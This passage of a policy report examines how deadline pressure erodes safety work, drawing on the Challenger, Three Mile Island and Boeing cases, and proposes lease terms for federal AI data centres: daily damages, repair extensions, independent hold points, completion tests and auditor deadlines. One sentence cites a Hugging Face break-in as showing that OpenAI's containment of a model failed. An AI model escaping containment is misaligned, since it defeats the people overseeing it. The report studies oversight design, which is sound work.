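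Barkett and colleagues describe four ways this happens and look for each of them at AI companies.

| Mechanism | Older case | Evidence from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce: people who urge caution have to prove that there is danger | After repeated delays, NASA launched *Challenger* over the objections of engineers who feared that cold would make its seals fail | Competition among a few companies, and between the United States and China |
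| False assurance: each success makes the next risk look smaller | Earlier shuttles had returned safely with eroded seals | Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety |
| Structural secrecy: warnings don't reach people who could act | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant handled small faults informally before the 1979 accident | Safety researchers resigned and said that products came first |
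| Weak independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf; two of the aircraft crashed | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own testing policies |

Boeing is probably the most useful parallel for model testing, because AI companies also decide whether their own products pass. The pressure on Boeing came from its competitor Airbus, which had announced a more efficient aircraft. Only the *Challenger* case involves a rush to meet a date, and NASA had set its own launch schedule.

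The evidence from AI companies is much thinner. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies just as it did at NASA, but three of the four works they cite in support are from 2018 or earlier, before the current race to release chatbots. They also cite the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that false assurance is dangerous. The break-in shows that OpenAI's containment failed, but not that earlier successes had made anyone careless.

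Barkett and colleagues also chose three organisations that had disasters. Many others may have worked under similar pressure without one, and they accept that their cases don't show how often such drift ends badly. They admit they "cannot offer a smoking gun", since resignations and revised safety policies could also mean that companies are learning.

They propose that policy changes should follow new safety information if companies are learning, but competitive events, such as a rival's launch, if standards are slipping. OpenAI's new rules of August 2026 fit the first pattern, because they followed a break-in and worrying test results. The shorter tests reported in 2025 fit the second, and Anthropic's decision to loosen a security standard about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 may fit it too. A few examples can't settle the matter, but researchers could check every published revision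 in the same way.

If standards slip in this way, removing a deadline may not be enough to restore them. In the worked example of the skipped power test, the developer weighs costs and would run the test if the incentives changed. But people who have come to see a one-week test as normal may keep using it after the pressure ends, as in Oliva and Sterman's model. One rushed launch could therefore affect later models, even those trained at sites with no public deadline.

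### Has a public date ever changed a test plan?

There is no known case in which a date in a public building contract changed the test plan for an AI model. In the cases above, the pressure to hurry came from rivals, investors or the companies' own launch dates, and the delays came from a security failure or bad test results.

This is weak evidence that public dates are harmless. The Paducah and Portsmouth leases were still unsigned in late August 2026, so such dates had hardly had a chance to affect testing. Companies also rarely publish how long they had planned to test a model, so outsiders would struggle to notice if a late building had shortened testing by two weeks. Even the agreement on evaluations in Order 14141 would not have set a minimum testing time.

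Competition alone has reportedly cut testing from months to days, so a building deadline would probably add little pressure to shorten testing in a strong market. It could add more if an AI company had tied a launch, a loan or a forecast to the opening of one site and had no other computers to use.

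## Contract terms that reduce the reward for shortcuts

A government that sets a building deadline in a lease can also decide what a developer loses by missing it, who can extend it and what counts as finished. Each choice changes one side of the shortcut inequality. Governments and builders already use most of the terms below in other contracts, but researchers have rarely measured how they affect safety.

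### Charging by the day

Some American highway departments use A+B bidding because a closed lane can delay thousands of drivers. Each builder bids a price (A) and a number of days (B). The department assigns a dollar value to each day, adds the value of the days to the price, and picks the lowest total. If a day is valued at $30,000, a bid of $20 million and 200 days totals $26 million and loses to a bid of $21 million and 150 days, which totals $25.5 million. The winner then pays for every day beyond its bid, and in some contracts earns a bonus for every day it saves.

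*Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) compared similar highway projects that California awarded between 2003 and 2008. Those with A+B contracts finished 30 to 40 percent faster, and commuters gained more than the extra amount the state paid. The paper estimated that using the most efficient version for every contract would have been worth $1.14 billion, or nearly 22 percent of the contracts' total value.

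Simulations in Lewis and Bajari's *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* suggest that better-designed daily charges would bring large benefits without adding much to builders' risk. The paper uses daily records of planned work, hours and delays on Minnesota highways to test the objection that such charges make builders bear too much risk from bad luck.

These estimates compare drivers' time with construction costs and leave out injuries. A builder can save days by planning well or by running 14-hour shifts, and the long shifts probably cause more accidents. Pyeon and Kim (2017) compared crashes at road projects with and without time incentives, before, during and after construction. They found no significant change in either group. This is mildly reassuring, but a count of road crashes would miss other injuries to workers, such as falls.

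Time incentives also cost money. Missouri's road contracts with these incentives finished on time more often than its average road contract, but their costs differed more from the budget, by about 4.5 percent.

For a data-centre lease, the daily charge for finishing late should reflect what the public loses from each day's delay, such as rent or tax revenue. American courts may refuse to enforce a charge far above any reasonable estimate of that loss. Bonuses for finishing early are riskier than charges for finishing late, because they reward shortcuts even on a project with plenty of spare time.

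### Milestone payments for chip factories

The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the Department of Commerce $39 billion to help companies build semiconductor factories in the United States. Companies pay for the work first, and the department reimburses them after they prove they have reached a milestone. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) counted 161 milestones across 40 projects, covering construction, equipment installation and qualification, and minimum production levels.

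The awards use up to three kinds of date, which GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes:

- The anticipated date is when the company expects to reach a milestone. Missing it costs nothing.
- The due date is the last day on which reaching the milestone still earns the payment.
- The clawback date applies to the whole project. If the company misses it, the department may demand back money it has already paid.

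By April 2026, 11 companies had received payments for 24 milestones. They had reached about half of these by the anticipated date, and had met the due date for every milestone that had one. Nine unfinished milestones were past their anticipated dates, but none of their due dates had arrived. So companies could miss an anticipated date without losing money, which is the main attraction of this design.

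The record doesn't show that the dates sped up the work. The first factory to finish, in Phoenix, was already under construction when Congress passed the act. The awards cover a median of only 14 percent of a project's expected cost, so customers and lenders often matter more. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that Intel postponed the opening of its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand. Micron postponed its first New York factory from 2028 to 2030, which the county government blamed on shortages of labour and supplies. TSMC reportedly brought its second Arizona factory forward by a year because of demand from AI customers.

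The department let one company finish two projects two years later than agreed so that the company could add another that would open sooner. In August 2025 it removed all of Intel's remaining milestones in exchange for shares. It then counted Intel's projects as complete because the company had spent enough money, and stopped requiring reports on the old milestones. If one of those milestones had been a safety test, Intel could have been paid without passing it. A lease should therefore keep its safety conditions in force even if the government later waives the dates.

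The law also kept the deadline for a 35 percent tax credit, which is available only for chip projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. A company with $20 billion of qualifying investment would lose $7 billion by starting a day late, which gives it a strong reason to break ground before the design is ready.

The chip awards are evidence that staged payments can tolerate delay, but not that they make building safer, because neither GAO report measures injuries or defects. Staged payments would also need adapting for AI sites, where the government mostly provides land. A developer could instead pay a deposit and get it back in stages. If the developer in the earlier worked example stood to lose a $20 million instalment instead of $200 million, skipping the power test would be worth $6 million, less than its expected cost of $20 million. However, the developer would have to borrow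 the deposit, which would raise the cost of the project.

### Extra time to fix a safety problem

Federal oil and gas suspensions cover storms and unavoidable accidents but are less clearly available for a company's own mistakes. A data-centre lease could cover both. A clause might read:

1. If anyone finds a fault that could injure people, damage the plant or expose model weights, the developer must stop the affected work and tell the certifier within two working days.
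2. Within five working days, the certifier decides whether the fault is real and how many days the repair and any repeated tests should take. Every date that depends on the affected work moves back by that number of days.
3. If the certifier answers late, the dates also move back by the length of its delay. Its silence never counts as approval of the work.
4. The developer keeps paying rent, continues all unaffected work and gives its subcontractors the same extra time.
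5. The developer gets no extra time for a fault that it concealed.
6. After 120 days of extensions in total, the certifier must publish its reasons for granting any more.

The certifier would be an engineering firm with no stake in the opening date. As with spectrum licences, the quick answer matters because a developer left waiting may speed up in case the answer is no.

Developers may cite safety to hold land without building on it, as critics say some oil companies do with suspensions. The fourth condition makes this difficult because a developer waiting for a better market wants to stop spending, but it would have to keep crews working on everything except the faulty part. The developer also needs a real fault, because the certifier can inspect a cracked pipe or a miswired switch. Large sites always have some faults, and a determined developer could report them one after another. But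 even if it wasted all 120 days, that would be about 3 percent of a ten-year operating period.

Another objection is that the clause rewards carelessness by giving a developer extra time, without penalty, to repair its own bad work. But the developer still loses revenue and pays for the repair, and without the extra time it would have more reason to hide the fault.

The clause can't change private contracts, so the government could ask to see matching terms in the customer's contract and the loan agreement before it signs the lease.

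### Hold points and who controls them

Builders of nuclear plants and large industrial sites write an inspection plan that lists hold points, which the crew can't pass without a signed release from a named inspector. The plan may also list witness points, where the crew invites the inspector but can carry on if nobody comes. Builders use hold points mostly where the next step, such as pouring concrete over steel bars or pressurizing a vessel, would hide a mistake or make it dangerous.

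American nuclear rules require that someone other than the person who did the work inspects it, and that quality staff have enough independence from cost and schedule to put safety first. The final hold point can be a government decision. Although the Vogtle project in Georgia was already years late, its owners could not load fuel into a new reactor in 2022 until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had found that the reactor met the acceptance criteria in its licence.

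A data centre might need hold points before crews cover cables, before they first switch on high-voltage equipment, before batteries go into service and before secret model weights arrive. If 20 hold points each stop the whole project for three days while it waits for an inspector, the project loses 60 days. The government can shorten the wait by paying for enough inspectors and including their visits in the schedule.

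An inspector helps only if they can refuse certification without risking their career. If the inspector reported to a department that had announced the opening date, that department would have the same conflict of interest as in the reactor programme.

A certifier that the developer chooses has a different conflict of interest, because a strict firm may not get the next job. An experiment published in 2013 tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

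For a federal data centre, the developer could pay into a similar fund, and a safety regulator outside the landlord department could choose the certifier. Neither the developer nor the landlord should be able to dismiss the certifier. This is fairly easy to arrange for fire and electrical safety, where there are established inspectors. It is harder for the security of model weights, because few people outside the AI companies and intelligence agencies know how to protect them.

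### Making the tests part of completion

A lease that measures completion only by power use rewards a developer for skipping a safety test. If the lease also requires the site to pass the test to count as complete, a developer that skips it will miss the deadline.

The lease would need to describe the tests in detail. For example, it could require each hall to run at its design load for 72 hours while engineers cut the grid supply and stop a cooling pump. The fire service could confirm that it receives alarms from the battery room. For security, authorised hackers could try to break in, and the certifier could check that everyone with access has a completed background check. The parties should agree on these standards before the developer finishes its design.

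This slows the government down somewhat, and it may cause disputes over whether a small failure counts. A hall could open with one broken camera and a short deadline to repair it, but not with failed backup power.

The definition also leaves the developer under time pressure. The developer may rush earlier work to leave time for the final tests, or push for an easier test, so the hold points are still useful.

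The definition of a finished building shouldn't include tests of AI models, because that would turn the building date into a deadline for model testing. The two are hardly linked now. A lease could instead require the AI company to complete its evaluations before it uses or releases a new model from the site, without setting a date for them.

### Deadlines for the safeguards themselves

Governments can also set dates for safety work. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies and the administration's AI task force added on December 3.

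| Date | Commitment | What a company could do at the least |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Give existing staff a new title |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract, with the work to follow |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Publish a vague plan |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Write down what it already does |
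| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Hold one short meeting |

The last column describes what the wording seems to permit, and the companies may do much more. But the dates make token compliance easy. The companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The hiring deadline is also a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have little to check a company against. The controls will monitor models "around critical areas", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A full definition of those areas was still missing, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting.

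There may also be too few good auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one AI developer's policy proposals, notes that the proposals rely on private assessors who would have to start from scratch. It suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess.

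Still, a weak deadline for hiring an auditor is probably better than none. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired one, and a company that hasn't by January will have to explain why. An auditor who starts early can also help write the standards.

A strict deadline for finishing the audit could lead auditors to rush their last checks, as drug reviewers may have done. A safer contract would set one date by which the auditor must have access to the company's systems, and another for a first public report that lists what the auditor has not yet examined. The auditor could then report on time without claiming that the audit was complete.

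### A late project under two leases

Suppose a data centre is due to open on June 30. On May 31, its engineers find that the backup power is miswired. The repair will take 20 days and the full test another 40, so an honest developer will open on July 30, a month late. Skipping the test would let the developer open on June 20. As in the earlier example, skipping the test costs the developer an expected $20 million, and each day of operation brings in $3 million.

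The first lease in the table has a $200 million cliff penalty. The other rows replace it with daily damages of $0.5 million and then add the other terms one at a time.

| Lease terms | Public penalty avoided by skipping the test | Extra revenue from skipping | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff penalty | $200m | $120m | Skip |
| Daily damages instead | $15m | $120m | Skip |
| Plus 20 days' extra time for the repair | $5m | $120m | Skip |
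| Plus a completion test that includes backup power | None | $120m | Skip |
| Plus a hold point before customers move in | None | None | Run the test |

In a strong market, the first three changes do not alter the developer's choice, because the revenue alone is six times the expected cost of the shortcut. Only the hold point removes that revenue. In a weak market, where the site has no customer yet and so earns no revenue, the cliff still makes the shortcut worthwhile, but daily damages are enough to deter it.

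Under the full set of terms, the developer opens on July 30 and pays $5 million for the ten late days that the extension doesn't cover. The government waits 40 days longer than it would have for the untested site, but it avoids an expected loss of $80 million if a failure would also cost other people $3 billion, as in the earlier example.

The developer could still fake the test results. If the certifier catches three fakes in four and makes the developer run the test, the lease needs a separate penalty of more than $35 million for faking to lose money on average. If the certifier catches only one in four, which may be more realistic for a skipped security check, the penalty has to exceed $315 million. A developer's project company may not have that much money, so paying for more inspections would probably work better than raising the penalty.
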